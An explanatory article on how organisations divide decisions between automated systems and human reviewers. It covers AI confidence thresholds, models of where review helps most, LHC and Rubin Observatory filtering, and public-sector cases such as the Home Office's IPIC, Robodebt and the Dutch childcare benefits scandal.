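A buyer who compares systems only by accuracy will miss differences in how well they identify their own errors. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each system using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

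In the first half, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the combined process of model and human review to be right at least 76% of the time, GPT-5.4 would have to pass 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 would have to pass 29.6%. Despite its slightly higher accuracy, GPT-5.4 would therefore need 960 more reviews per 10,000 cases.

Sonnet 5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. In the half of cases where each model was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no relationship with how well confidence ranked the answers. Some of Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate cases with the same score. One of these models met the target only by sending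 every case to a person.

The exact gap between 39.2% and 29.6% deserves less weight than the general finding. Each system uses only certain confidence values, so its threshold can move only in jumps, and most systems overshot the 76% target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

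They also assumed, without having anyone carry out the reviews, that reviewers would be right in 90% of the cases they received. The experiments on human review suggest that this may be optimistic for cases selected for being difficult. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would have needed reviewers who were right 80.5% of the time. Review also left many confident errors in place. By calculation from the published results, about 16% of the answers that Sonnet 5 would have issued without review were wrong, as were about 22% of GPT-5.4's.

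Routing some decisions to people also improves accuracy less as the machine gets better. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 people judged whether statements were true, with help from the 2024 model GPT-4o. When the AI put the chance of truth at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people those that the AI scored between 33% and 69%. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 73.5% when people decided everything with the AI's help. In a second experiment with new participants, the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

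Most of the gain came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Hiding the AI's assessment from the people who received the uncertain cases lowered predicted accuracy by only 0.3 points. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The participants were members of the public, so specialists might improve accuracy more. An organisation that set its threshold for last year's model should nonetheless check whether its reviewers still improve the results.

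### Spending review where it improves results most

Confidence scores help to choose between individual cases, but a manager may also have to divide reviewers among several kinds of work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a mathematical model for this. If $\sigma$ is the share of tasks of one kind that the machine gets right before anyone corrects it, the model places work under supervision in proportion to

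$$\sigma\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)},$$

up to a maximum that depends on the machine's record. The expression is largest when the machine is right about 75% of the time. At 99% it is less than a third of its peak, because reviewers would rarely find anything to correct. At 30% it is about two-fifths of the peak, because so many outputs would need redoing that a person might as well do the job.

The idea is sensible, but the 75% figure depends on Azevedo's assumption about how quickly the cost of supervision rises. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, so a manager would have to give extra weight to a task in which the machine is 99% accurate but its rare mistakes cause people to lose their homes.

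The model also gives the minimum share of outputs that people must review to reach a target. If reviewers catch a share $k$ of errors and the target is $p$, that share is

$$\frac{p-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)k}.$$

If a machine is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, people have to review at least 85% of outputs to reach 80% accuracy. To raise accuracy from 93% to 95% with a 60% catch rate, the benefits agency would have to review about 4,760 cases a day. Its actual 720 reviews a day would raise accuracy only to 93.3%. However, the formula assumes that reviewed cases contain errors at the average rate, so good routing can achieve higher accuracy with the same number of reviews. If the 720 lowest-confidence cases contained a third of all errors, reviewers would correct 140 and accuracy would reach 94.4%, still short of the 95% target.

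Azevedo warns that successful review can hide a machine that is getting worse. If the machine is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 90% of final results are right. If the machine's accuracy then falls to 60%, 88% of final results are still right. A manager who sees only final results may give the machine more authority just as it becomes less accurate, so the organisation should record the machine's recommendations before anyone corrects them. Where one program feeds several others, it also helps to review the early step first, so that a reviewer can correct a claimant's income once instead of correcting three benefit calculations that use it.

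Azevedo tested the model only on simulated data and a reconstructed software workflow. In one simulation, sending work to the right reviewer and putting uncertain items first raised quality from 54.5% to 57.9%. A shortage of reviewers did more damage than any other single problem tested. Routing can ease that shortage but not remove it.

### Limiting how many cases enter

If no selection rule reduces the work to what reviewers can handle, an organisation can restrict what comes in. Naito argues for this at patent offices and journals, where AI has made submissions easy to write. A limit on submissions slows the growth of the workload, whereas hiring only postpones the overload. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

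Limiting only the number of submissions encourages people to submit longer documents, so Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, also scores each submission by features that a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. Ordinary submissions from people within their allowance go straight to the queue. Anyone who wants to submit more, or something unusually large, must first wait under a verified identity. In Naito's example, a submission that scores eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. Nobody has to judge a submission's quality to decide whether it may enter the queue. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, such as 100 a week in total, and carry unfinished cases over instead of rushing them.

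In simulations, the full proposal delayed the point at which load exceeds capacity by a median of three years, compared with adding reviewers alone. If submitters learned to get around the scoring within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs. These results depend on assumed growth rates, since no institution has tried the design. The limit per person was the more reliable part, especially where submissions grew by 50% to 100% a year, but it rarely had any effect where volume was stable. The design only postpones the shortage. In the median run, half of all demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year, compared with 82% when only reviewers were added.

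Those excess cases belong to people who have to wait or go without a decision. Waiting is hardest for people who are disabled, live far from an office or can't afford time off, while a company can pay someone to wait. If a submission is worth $10,000 and a stand-in costs $30 an hour, even a 300-hour wait would not deter the company. Naito acknowledges these drawbacks and does not recommend the waiting scheme as it stands, but presents it as proof that some such mechanism is possible. The proposed safeguards include protecting the legal filing date, exempting urgent proceedings and granting hardship waivers. Legal resistance is also likely, as the US patent office adopted a limit on the number of claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

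Naito's main defence is that an overloaded institution already rations its attention, only less openly, so submitters also lose something when reviewers merely glance at their submissions. This argument is persuasive for patents, where a careless grant can harm other people for years, but much weaker for benefits. Claims rise when people lose work or fall ill, not because claims have become easy to write, and claimants can't apply to another agency instead. If the agency held back 100 claims a day for 30 days each, its reviewers would have more time per file, but 3,000 people would be waiting for money at any moment. The agency's error rate would not include these people because their cases would still be undecided.

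## Filtering research data that no one will ever see

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. Physicists call a detector's record of one crossing an *event*. The experiments can't store every event, so automatic filters called *triggers* keep about one in 20,000, according to Traczyk's *Smarter decisions at the speed of collisions*. Vami (2026) writes in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that an event rejected by a trigger "can never be recovered".

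The laboratory would need 400 million people working at any moment to give every event ten seconds of human attention. They would still be too slow, because the first filter must accept or reject each event within about four microseconds. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 in data that had passed through such filters, and hardly anyone doubts the discovery on the grounds that no person approved the rejections.

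### Two filters in a row

ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose experiments at the LHC, filter events in two stages. The first runs on programmable chips, which don't have time to read out the whole detector for every crossing and so use coarse or partial information, according to the SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025). At CMS, this stage cuts 40 million events a second to 100,000, deciding on each event within 3.8 microseconds, as *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports. The second stage is software that has more time and can use data from the full detector. To reach an overall rate of one event in 20,000, it has to keep about one in 50 of those it receives, or roughly 2,000 a second.

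The stage with the worst information therefore rejects 99.75% of events, and the later stage, which has better information, can't recover those rejected by mistake. A benefits office would have the same weakness if a quick automated screening refused most claims before anyone had gathered the documents.

Physicists traditionally write the first-stage rules by hand. A rule might keep every event that contains a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, above a certain momentum. In 2024 CMS had 141 such algorithms and kept an event if any of them selected it, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). Each algorithm reflects somebody's idea of what might be interesting. Broader rules let through so many events that physicists have to set high momentum thresholds, and so lose new particles that would appear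 at low energy. In a conference talk, Zipper (2024) asked how to stop rejecting data "because we don't know what to look for".

### Scoring how unusual a collision is

CMS's answer was to add two programs, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that pick out events for being unusual. Both build on an *autoencoder*, a neural network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. If engineers train it on ordinary collisions, it learns to rebuild ordinary collisions well and does badly on anything else. The rebuilding error can then serve as an anomaly score,

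$$s=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')^2,$$

where $x_i$ are the measured values and $x_i'$ the rebuilt ones. Suppose an ordinary event has the values 5, 3 and 1, and the network rebuilds them as 4.9, 3.1 and 1. The score is 0.02. If an odd event has the values 5, 3 and 9 and the network returns 5, 3.5 and 2, the score is 49.25. The trigger keeps events that score above a threshold.

AXOL1TL has used this score since its 2025 version, according to Giacalone's *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026). The version that ran in 2024 left out the rebuilding step and used only the first half of the network. Its score was the sum of the squares of that half's outputs, which tend to stay near zero for ordinary events.

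The two programs use different information. AXOL1TL receives a list of objects the electronics already identified, including up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, and four muons. CICADA works earlier, on the raw pattern of energy in part of the detector, so it can respond to things missing from that list. Its full autoencoder was too large for the chips, so the engineers trained a much smaller network to predict the large one's score.

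The training events come from *zero-bias* data, which CMS collects for short periods by saving crossings without applying any physics filter. Gandrakota (2024) reports that the team trained both programs on half of a 2023 zero-bias sample and kept the other half for testing. If the team had used events selected by the existing rules, the programs would have learned to treat those kinds of events as normal.

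The team can also use a random sample to set the threshold. To select 1,000 of the 40 million events each second, it needs the score that only one in 40,000 random events exceeds. Gandrakota estimated that, at that rate, AXOL1TL would improve the first stage's efficiency by 46% for one exotic decay of the Higgs boson.

### What the two programs kept, and what they may have lost

In its August 2026 note, the CMS Collaboration reports that each program needs 50 to 80 nanoseconds to score an event. During 2024 the two programs selected more than four billion events for storage, including almost 740 million that no other first-stage algorithm would have kept. Other algorithms also selected the rest, which made up more than four-fifths of the total. The 740 million additional events took up less than 1% of the first stage's output, according to Vami.

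CMS does not claim that the 740 million events contain anything new, and the search through them is still to come. CMS has shown that AXOL1TL's scores respond to real physics. When a particle decays into two muons, its mass can be calculated from their energies and directions, so a known particle appears as a peak in a chart of the masses calculated from muon pairs. Peaks for two known particles, the J/psi and the Z boson, stand out in the events that AXOL1TL chose, although it had no information about either. The peak for the Z boson, the rarer of the two, stood out more. These peaks are good evidence that AXOL1TL is not just selecting noise, but conventional triggers find the Z boson too, so the result is weak evidence of how many unknown particles AXOL1TL would catch.

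Vami describes a tougher test on stored data, in which CMS physicists applied a related method to jets that included some from the top quark, without labelling any of them. The method isolated the top quark's jets. From these unusual events alone, the physicists could work out that something with a mass of about 173 GeV was breaking into three parts, one of them a b quark, which matches the top quark's properties. Physicists then used five methods of this general kind to search data from 2016 to 2018 for unknown heavy particles and found no significant excess. In trials with artificial signals, all five were more sensitive than a general search and less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal.

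The programs are also unintentionally biased towards busy events with many particles and high energy, which the other rules mostly collect anyway. The CMS note warns that the training data, the inputs and the design each introduce some bias, although Traczyk writes that the approach lets physicists select events "in an unbiased way". An event in which a new particle left only a faint, low-energy trace could still be discarded. *DECADE* (2025) proposes setting separate thresholds for different levels of momentum, so that low-momentum events are compared only with each other. Its tests suggest that this needs little extra time or hardware.

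Conditions at the collider also change. If more protons collide in each crossing, or part of the detector responds differently, ordinary events look strange and their scores shift. CMS therefore has to monitor the programs continuously and retrain them periodically. It also relied on thresholds to control how many events get through. The SMARTHEP Network warns that the number of events can expose failures that nobody foresaw. At 40 million decisions a second, a fault that affects one event in a billion would occur every 25 seconds.

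ATLAS has been more cautious with its anomaly trigger, GELATO. Giacalone reports that GELATO was passing one event a second at the first stage and one every ten seconds at the second, while the team studied how to reach its targets of 500 and ten events a second.

None of these filters is currently selecting collisions. According to ATLAS (2026), the LHC's latest run ended on 27 June 2026, and beams will return in 2030 at much higher intensity, with around 200 proton collisions expected in each crossing. The present models learned what is ordinary from far less crowded events, so they will need new training data.

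### Seven million changes in the sky

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile keeps its images, but people can't look at everything that changes in them. Its telescope photographs a new region of sky about every 40 seconds. Software subtracts an older image of the same region and, usually within two minutes, sends out a public alert for each thing that has appeared, moved, brightened or faded. The observatory issued 800,000 alerts on the first night, 24 February 2026, and should eventually produce up to seven million a night, as Groff and Suter (2026) report in *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine*.

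Looking through seven million alerts a night at ten seconds each would take 19,444 hours, which is six hours of work every night for about 3,240 people.

The actual rate has been much lower. Astronomy's *Vera C. Rubin Observatory days away from launching decade-long sky survey* put it at roughly 100,000 a night in June, which 46 people could glance through in six hours each. One reason is that the software can't detect a change where it has no template. In May, Blum (2026) announced plans to increase the volume about tenfold by adding templates. In one colour filter, coverage would rise from 37 to 436 sky areas. The ten-year survey began on the night of 29 June, according to Rubin Observatory's *2026-07-10 Early Operations Update -> Start of LSST* (2026).

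The latest figures come from the night of 26 November, when the telescope reopened after eleven nights of repairs to the camera's cooling system. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports 23,301 good detections of change in 17 processed images, or about 1,370 per image. Seven million alerts over an eight-hour night would average about 9,700 per image. The comparison is rough because it uses one short night, mostly in a single filter, but it suggests that Rubin was still well below its planned rate.

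Astronomers receive the alerts through programs called *brokers*, which compare them with existing catalogues, suggest what each object is and pass on the ones a particular team wants. Lasair, a British broker, handled all 800,000 alerts on the first night. Its lead developer, Roy Williams, says in Rubin UK's *Lasair ingests 800,000 Rubin alerts as public alerts stream begins* (2026) that "each user imagines and creates their own filter". One astronomer might ask for possible supernovae near known galaxies, and another for young stars that suddenly brighten.

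Mistakes are easier to recover from here than in a collider trigger. The alerts are public and there are seven official brokers, so an object that one filter misses may turn up in another. Astronomers can also go back to the images years later, but by then they can't point a second telescope at the first hours of an explosion, which for some supernovae are the hours they most want to see.

People still review some Rubin discoveries. On 5 February 2026 the observatory sent about 20,000 candidate discoveries in one batch to the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the world's catalogue of asteroids and comets. The centre built a separate automatic process for Rubin's data, which fits an orbit to each candidate and rejects those that don't fit. It also added more manual vetting than other submissions get (Minor Planet Center *Newsletter*, 2026). The centre set aside several hundred cases for further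 analysis because the observations might have belonged to objects already in the catalogue. At ten minutes each, 500 cases would take about 83 hours to review, while all 20,000 would take over 3,300. The centre has good reason to check individual cases carefully, since a wrong match would corrupt the recorded orbit of a real object.

### Why physicists can let the machine decide

The machine has four microseconds to judge each collision, but people decide what the triggers select, how much capacity each one gets and what counts as passing a test. They can take months over these choices and argue about them with colleagues.

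Software may also take over some of this work. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) uses public CMS data to test controllers that adjust thresholds as conditions change and divide capacity among several triggers. Physicists would set the controller's goals and penalties instead of each threshold. That could make better use of limited storage, but a controller that holds the event rate steady would hide a jump in the rate, which can be the first sign of a faulty detector. Operators would therefore have to watch how far the controller had moved the thresholds.

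The random sample is the main protection against judging a filter only by what it kept. Because CMS saves some crossings without filtering them, physicists can run a trigger on those events afterwards and see what it would have thrown away. This works well for common kinds of event but badly for very rare ones, even when the sample is as large as the usual formulas for common errors require. If a new process happens once in ten billion crossings, a random sample of ten million will probably not contain an example.

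To check how well a trigger catches rare processes, physicists rely on simulated signals and on particles they already know. The ALICE experiment, which studies collisions of heavy nuclei, tested a neural network that throws out unlikely-looking clusters of detector signals. Giacalone reports that it removed up to 18% of the stored clusters and left the peaks of three known particles unchanged. That result is reassuring for particles that behave like those three. But physicists can't simulate a signal that nobody has imagined, and it has no known peak to check, so they can't measure how often the trigger would catch it. They accept this risk because they can't store all 40 million events a second.

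They can also correct for many of the errors they do measure. Suppose tests show that a trigger keeps 80% of a certain kind of event, and 800 of them appear in the stored data. About 1,000 must have happened. The 200 missing events make the result slightly less precise but not wrong, because the physicists want to know how often the process occurs. As the CMS note points out, they draw conclusions from large samples, not individual events. The collider will also produce the same process again, so running it a little longer can make up for a missed event.

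### When each case is a person

A benefits agency can use some of the same methods as particle physicists. Its staff can write and test the rules before the software decides anything, and they can examine a random sample of claims in full. They can also plant cases with known answers to check the software, roughly as physicists use the Z boson to check their filters.

Correcting an average for missing cases can be good enough for a physics paper, but it doesn't help people who were wrongly refused benefits. If an audit shows that the software wrongly refuses 200 of every 1,000 eligible claimants, the agency can estimate how many people it has harmed and report an accurate total to the government. But it can't identify those people from the estimate, so they remain unpaid. A correct decision for the next claimant also doesn't make up for a wrongful refusal, whereas physicists can replace a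 lost collision with another.

Known answers are also less dependable when the data is about people. Benefit rules change, whereas the mass of the Z boson stays the same. Collisions don't react to the trigger, but claimants and their advisers may learn which words lead to a refusal and avoid them. People who commit fraud have even more reason to study the filter.

Keeping a random unfiltered sample can also be harder, because some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. A bank could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This would cost money but give the bank an equivalent of zero-bias data. A court could likewise release a random sample of the defendants whom the software rates as dangerous, but few judges would agree to that, and jailing low-risk defendants at random to complete the comparison would be indefensible.

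CMS has to destroy most of its data because it cannot store it all, but a claimant's file takes up almost no space, so the agency can keep every refused claim, with the recommendation and the evidence behind it. If the agency later finds that the software applied the wrong rule, it can reopen all the affected files.

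## Reviewing recommendations about immigration and benefits

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what its enforcement staff should do next about people who may have no right to stay. Accepting a recommendation can be a step towards detaining someone, removing them from the country, or passing their details to a public body that may stop their benefits. The program applies rules written by officials and does not use machine learning.

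The Home Office has published very little about it. The campaign group Privacy International and several law firms and charities obtained training guides and other internal documents, mostly through freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* describes their contents. The Home Office blacked out parts of the guides, and the guides show what caseworkers see on the screen but not how carefully they use it.

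### A screen on which accepting is easier

A manager chooses a type of enforcement action and assigns a group of caseworkers to it. In some versions the manager can also filter the queue, for example by age or nationality. A caseworker then opens a recommendation and sees tabs on the person's details, documents, family, vulnerabilities and "barriers" to removal, such as a pending asylum claim. The guide on preparing removals tells caseworkers to consult two other Home Office databases before deciding, but the guide on people refused under the scheme for EU citizens doesn't include this instruction for the first decision.

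The caseworker can accept the recommendation, reject it or, in most versions, put it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation, but to reject a recommendation the caseworker must pick a reason from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". Putting a case on hold also requires a reason. In the removals version, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also update other systems so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again.

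Caseworkers also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. In several versions, including the one for removals, they have five days to change an acceptance on that screen and 20 days to change a rejection.

The guides say that the reasons for rejection help the Home Office find faults in its rules and data. This is sensible, but wrongly accepted recommendations would also reveal faults. The menu may also have served this purpose poorly, because the Home Office's evaluation found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often.

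Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that officials with targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp recommendations if accepting them is much less work than rejecting them. The patent examiners described earlier, who also had to justify only their rejections, granted more applications when they had less time. This makes the argument plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect in IPIC. The Home Office could measure it by requiring a short reason for acceptances as well as rejections in a random half of cases. If caseworkers accepted 95% of recommendations when only rejections needed a reason and 90% when both did, the difference in effort would account for about five acceptances per hundred recommendations.

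### The Home Office's answer and the complaint

The Home Office says that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also says that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action until someone enters the acceptance in the main casework system. The guide on digital reporting, which lets people on immigration bail check in electronically, supports this last point. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, accepted the Home Office's description in its *Decision notice* (2024), but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold documents and did not decide whether its use of the program complied with data protection law.

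Even without an acceptance target, caseworkers have a reason to choose the quicker answer if managers expect them to finish a certain number of cases a day. An official can also "consider" a recommendation for ten seconds or for half an hour. The time spent on each case and the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch would show how carefully they review recommendations, but the Home Office has published neither.

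Privacy International filed its data protection complaint on 18 August 2025, asking for an order to stop the Home Office processing personal data with IPIC and a related program for electronic tagging. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the claims. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was trialling or using. As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have announced a decision.

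The delay doesn't mean that the complaint has failed. After Privacy International raised concerns about a pilot that tracked up to 600 migrants with ankle tags, the regulator began discussing the pilot with the Home Office in August 2022 and issued an enforcement notice about 19 months later, in March 2024 (ICO, 2024). The IPIC complaint is not yet 16 months old. The regulator may also have a backlog. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and were threatening legal action.

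### Override rates and missing options

The Home Office has not published an override rate for IPIC. Its evaluation mentions an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems, which could mean that the recommendations were better or that staff questioned them less.

The related tagging program shows how a form can limit what reviewers decide. The program calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time a person had to wear an ankle tag, then recommended either keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. It never recommended ending the tracking, and the standard review forms had no text for that outcome. If a caseworker chose the handheld tracker, a quality check could send the decision back for changes, but if the caseworker kept the ankle tag, the check produced only a feedback report. Caseworkers who wanted to avoid extra work therefore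 had a reason to keep the tag.

Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, Home Office staff carried out 1,768 of these quarterly reviews and ended tracking in 0.9% of them, or about 16. The low rate is better evidence of a badly designed form than of the poor human review that Privacy International sees in it, because a careful caseworker could have agreed with every recommendation the form offered and still thought that the person shouldn't be tracked at all. The Home Office says it dropped the program in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved work, but lawyers later received a letter dated May 2024 that mentioned an automated recommendation in a client's case.

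Spain and Poland have published figures that are closer to true override rates.

| System | What the reviewer could do | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Keep the risk level or raise it | Police kept it in 95% of cases |
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | Keep or change the category | Advisers changed it in 0.58% of cases |
| Tagging reviews, UK | Choose between an ankle tag and a handheld tracker | Staff ended tracking in 0.9% of reviews, which is not an override rate |
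| IPIC, UK | Accept, reject or, in most versions, hold | None |

In Spain, a police officer fills in a questionnaire about a woman who has reported abuse, and VioGén calculates the risk that her partner will attack her again. The officer can raise the risk level but not lower it, and so can correct the program only when it underestimates the danger, which is the more serious mistake. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, the program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These cases show that the 95% included some ratings that officers had good reason to question. They don't give VioGén's error rate, since most women with low scores were not killed.

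Polish advisers changed about six categories in every thousand, according to the figure that the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained from the labour ministry. The advisers knew the job seekers personally, while the program worked from a short questionnaire, so it is hard to believe that they disagreed with it so rarely. They more likely left categories unchanged because of the excessive workloads and discouragement from managers mentioned at the start.

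### Robodebt, a wrong rule applied without staff

The Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients. The program compared the income that people had reported to the benefits agency every two weeks with the annual income that their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match, it sent the person a letter asking for an explanation. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find old payslips, it divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights of employment on record and used that average to calculate a debt.

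This goes wrong when someone's earnings vary. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they claim a benefit. Their tax record shows A$26,000 from one employer for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the program calculates that the agency overpaid them by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The agency then demands A$5,525 from them, although they reported everything correctly and owe nothing.

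Before Robodebt, staff who investigated a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. The scheme removed most of the staff checks and left recipients to find the evidence. The agency had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, but a Senate inquiry heard in 2017 that it was sending as many as 20,000 letters a week. In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

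However, people made the most important decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that officials designed the scheme, ministers promoted it, and the government continued it despite internal legal advice from 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In an early phase in 2015, staff applied the averaging by hand. A reviewer who checked only the program's arithmetic would have approved the A$5,525 debt, because the arithmetic was right. To prevent the error, the reviewer would have needed the worker's payslips and the authority to reject an average as proof of a debt.

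### The Dutch scandal, a score followed by harsh investigation

Staff played a much larger part when the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a program that gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The program did not decide whether parents had committed fraud or calculate what they had to repay. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the program didn't show staff why a score was high, so they opened a file with a suspicion about the parent but no particular fact to check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality in the scoring.

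Staff then demanded documents, stopped payments and ordered parents to repay. Under a strict reading of the law, a family could lose the whole benefit over a small fault. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove they had paid the last €500 of their own share might have to return all €10,000. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which upheld this reading until 2019. The government resigned a month after the report appeared.

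Some of the worst treatment did not start with the score. In the case that first drew attention to the scandal, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it. Removing the program would not have helped those families, and neither would adding another reviewer who had to follow the same strict rule. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

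### Designing a review that can change the outcome

Making it equally easy to accept or reject a recommendation is probably the cheapest improvement. A benefits agency could ask reviewers for one sentence in either case, naming the document that supports their decision. At 30 seconds per case, this would take six hours a day for the 720 cases in the earlier example, or 5% of the reviewers' time. Reviewers may start pasting in the same sentence, but that would be easy to spot. The agency should also give reviewers the same amount of time to reverse either decision.

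Reviewers also need the original evidence, which summaries can obscure. The Home Office has developed a program that summarises asylum interviews, and in a pilot 9% of its summaries were inaccurate. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned, criticises the program because caseworkers can't trace a statement in the summary back to the interview. They could find the errors only by reading the transcript, which would use up much of the time that the summary saved. Linking each statement to its source passage would make checking quicker, but it wouldn't reveal omissions. Applicants could spot many of these, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary.

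Access to the file is of limited use if the file is wrong and nobody can correct it. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced a border database called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected mistakes immediately. Helios users had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original record, but they had no proper system for doing so and were instructed to leave personal information out of their reports. In ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. A temporary reporting system followed a year later. By March 2026, officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Without such a system,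 a border officer could see that a record was wrong and let the traveller through, but the next officer might stop the same person again.

Reviewers who disagree with a recommendation must be able to choose any lawful outcome. The tagging form would need an option to end tracking, and Dutch staff would have needed the power to reclaim only the €500 in dispute. An agency can check its form by asking experienced staff to write the right outcome for each of a few dozen old cases on a blank page, then counting how many of those outcomes a reviewer could have selected on the form. Managers also have to give reviewers enough time to choose the right outcome, since an extra option won't help a caseworker who has one minute per file.

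Appeals can catch what reviewers miss, but only if people know what to appeal against. Privacy International found that the Home Office doesn't tell people that IPIC has processed their data. Many would struggle to appeal even if they knew, as an estimated 57% of people claiming asylum had no legal aid representative in late 2024.

When an appeal shows that a rule is wrong, the agency should also change the rule. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the government didn't challenge them in court or stop using the method, so other people continued to receive demands until late 2019. An agency that loses an appeal should record why, search for other cases with the same fault and reopen them without waiting for each person to complain.

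### Who is harmed by waiting

Reviewing recommendations takes time, and slow decisions harm people too. In a press release quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service, the Home Office said that using AI in asylum cases would speed up decisions and keep applicants from being "stuck in limbo". It expected to save up to an hour per case. The legal opinion for Open Rights Group is highly critical of the programs, but it accepts that the backlog is making greater speed essential.

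The argument for quick review is stronger than critics of automation sometimes admit. Suppose a benefits office has 12,000 undecided claims and can finish 100 a day with careful review or 300 with quick review. The average wait is 60 working days with careful review and 20 with quick review, so quick review reduces the total wait by 480,000 working days. Suppose it also raises wrongful refusals from 3% of claims to 6%, which harms another 360 people. If half of them win an appeal after 200 working days and the other half go without payments for three years, they lose about 171,000 working days in total, so quick review does less harm when harm is measured in days.

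But days are a poor measure when a few people bear most of the loss. Someone who goes without an income for three years may lose their home, while most people can get through an extra 40 days, even if they have to borrow. And no amount of waiting is equivalent to sending a refugee back to a country where they face torture.

The office can also review claims at different speeds. Suppose 9,000 of the 12,000 claims clearly qualify. If staff approve those first at 300 a day and then examine the other 3,000 carefully at 100 a day, the average wait is 22.5 days, almost as short as with quick review, and nobody gets a hurried refusal. The Home Office tried something similar in 2023, when it let applicants from five countries with very high approval rates fill in a questionnaire, so that staff could grant clear cases without a full interview. This works only if staff can recognise clear cases quickly.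 Some people will also receive money or status that they would have been refused after a longer review.

The backlog argument is much weaker for decisions that take something away. IPIC recommends enforcement, and few people want the Home Office to decide sooner whether to detain or remove them, though people already in detention may. Robodebt pursued debts that were often several years old, and recipients would not have been harmed if staff had spent another month looking for payslips.

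Who bears the cost of a slow review also depends on whether payments continue during it. The Dutch tax authority stopped payments before investigating, so every delay left families without the money for longer. Suppose an agency spends six months investigating 200 families who each receive €600 a month, and finds that 20 don't qualify. Continuing to pay all of them would mean overpaying €72,000, some of which the agency could recover, while stopping payments would withhold €648,000 from the 180 families who do qualify.

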